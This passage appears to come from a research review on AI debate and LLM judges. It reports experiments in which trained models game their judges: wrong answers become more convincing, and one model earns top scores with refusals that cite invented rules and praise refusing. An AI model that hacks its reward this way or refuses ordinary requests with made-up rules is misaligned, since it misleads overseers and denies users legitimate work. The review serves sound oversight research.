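The most convincing solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and a 33% chance when n is 20. Critics work the same way, except that they favour critiques that lower the judge's score. The simulation first finds the critic's choices, then ranks the solutions by how convincing they remain after those critiques.

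On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting the solutions that most convinced the judge raised the acceptance rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. The other 18 questions, tested with the same models and protocol, were grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. On the puzzles, selecting the solutions that most convinced the judge, without a critic, raised the answer model's accuracy by about 20 points, so the judge's errors did much less harm there. On the proofs, a critic helped, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

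On programs and puzzles, the debate helped more than giving the answer model a similar amount of extra thinking, so the extra text wasn't the reason for the gains. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking helped more than the debate.

Making the critic stronger had no clear effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques gave about the same accuracy as using ordinary ones. In a follow-up, additional critiques helped mostly because averaging the judge's scores over many of them made each solution's score less noisy, rather than by finding the strongest attack.

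In one published example, the critique that most lowered the judge's confidence in a program was right that the program was wrong, but it miscalculated the correct answer. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and it used a formula that fitted the one example in the problem. For a star with two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The strongest critique said the correct value was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The correct value is 5, because it takes one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre and an average of three more to reach the other tip.

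The finding that an untrained critic is good enough conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which frozen critics did no better than having no critic. The difference may arise because best-of-N can only pick from solutions that the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. Training can turn a rare trick that works on every problem, such as the fake verdicts, into a habit, and a frozen critic may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of best-of-N, and with 28 questions its method could also miss a small benefit from stronger critics.

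### Equal searches over images

An experiment with images tests whether a debate opponent helps the judge work out the truth or only stops a strong model from exploiting a fixed judge. It adds a consultancy baseline to the design from the 2018 paper that introduced debate.

The researchers divided each image into 36 squares and let the judge, a small neural network, see four of them. In consultancy, an agent that sees the whole image gives an answer about what it shows and picks all four squares. It chooses whichever answer it can make most convincing, like the trained consultant in Roger's argument for open consultancy. In debate, the agent gives an answer, and then it and an opponent each pick two squares. The agents needed no training because a computer could search for the best moves.

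The first judge was trained on random squares and then frozen. As the consultant searched harder for convincing squares, accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points across all six versions of the image sets. Accuracy hardly changed under debate, so debate ended up 5 to 23 points ahead of consultancy. But simply averaging the frozen judge's verdicts over random squares was almost as accurate as debate, which never led by more than 3 points.

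The researchers then trained new judges on the correct labels during play, so that each judge could adapt to the protocol. Consultancy and debate had the same budget of 1,296 candidate selections per image. On handwritten digits, when the judge could see the agent's answer, the agent was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and at most 94.1% in debate, so debate no longer had an advantage once the judge could learn from being fooled. The opponent seems to have protected the frozen judge without teaching it anything. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results, where the main benefit was that the frozen judge stayed reliable for longer.

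Still, the experiment is a hard test for debate because the opponent uses up half the squares and neither side can explain what a square shows. Explanations may matter more in mathematics, where the judge sees everything and has to follow the reasoning.

### Judge hacking without a weaker judge

If judge hacking happens only when the judge is weaker, a strong enough judge would prevent it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested Qwen3-4B as its own judge. The model answered grade-school math problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. It then judged its answers without an answer key and trained on the ones it accepted.

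After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Its wrong answers had become more convincing, including to other judges. Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 77% of those it gave afterwards. Even when Zhou required judges from three different model families to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

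When the judge worked without seeing the proposed answer, it solved about 93% of the problems on which that answer was wrong. It was far better at solving problems than the answer model, because the answer model wasn't allowed to reason properly. But when the judge saw the proposed answer and was told to recalculate and compare, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When Zhou made it commit to its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Using this method as the reward also prevented judge hacking during training.

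The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. A judge that can't will usually produce some other wrong answer and then reject correct solutions along with incorrect ones. The method is therefore least useful when the answer model is much stronger than the judge, which is the case debate is meant for.

Zhou also shows how far a judge can overstate a model's accuracy:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

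The difference can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because the judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. When the same model could reason step by step, it was right 84% of the time and the difference was only 9 points. A model that is mostly right leaves less room for judge hacking, whatever the gap between it and the judge.

In the second test, reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general requests without an answer key, such as writing tasks. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that also graded the trained models at the end.

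Every judge that gave a score without reasoning first eventually failed, including the 14B judge, which was larger than any of the answer models. The answer models earned nearly perfect scores from the judge while their scores from the examiner fell. With larger judges, this took longer, and the examiner's scores reached a higher peak first.

Judges that reasoned before scoring only appeared to solve the problem. The examiner's scores rose along with theirs, but the best-scoring model's outputs were refusals that cited invented rules against the requests and praised the decision to refuse. This 8-billion-parameter model had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to that of the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Rewriting the examiner's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

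Tests on fixed answers did not predict these results. In those tests, a 14B non-reasoning judge with a list of criteria for each request agreed with the examiner slightly more closely than the 8B reasoning judge did (0.90 versus 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). But models trained against the 14B judge learned to fool only that judge, while models trained against the 8B judge learned to fool the examiner as well. The reasoning judges had been trained on the examiner's written reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses. When reasoning judges were trained without it, the models learned tricks that didn't work on the examiner.

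Judge hacking therefore doesn't require a weaker judge. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts it. But a weaker judge seems to fail sooner, as happened when Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning, when the other mathematics team used Llama instead of Qwen, and when Liu and colleagues used smaller judges.

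These results also complicate Kenton and colleagues' proposal to try debate next on tasks without an answer key and use a more powerful model to check the results. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the more powerful model gave its highest scores to the answers that had fooled it.
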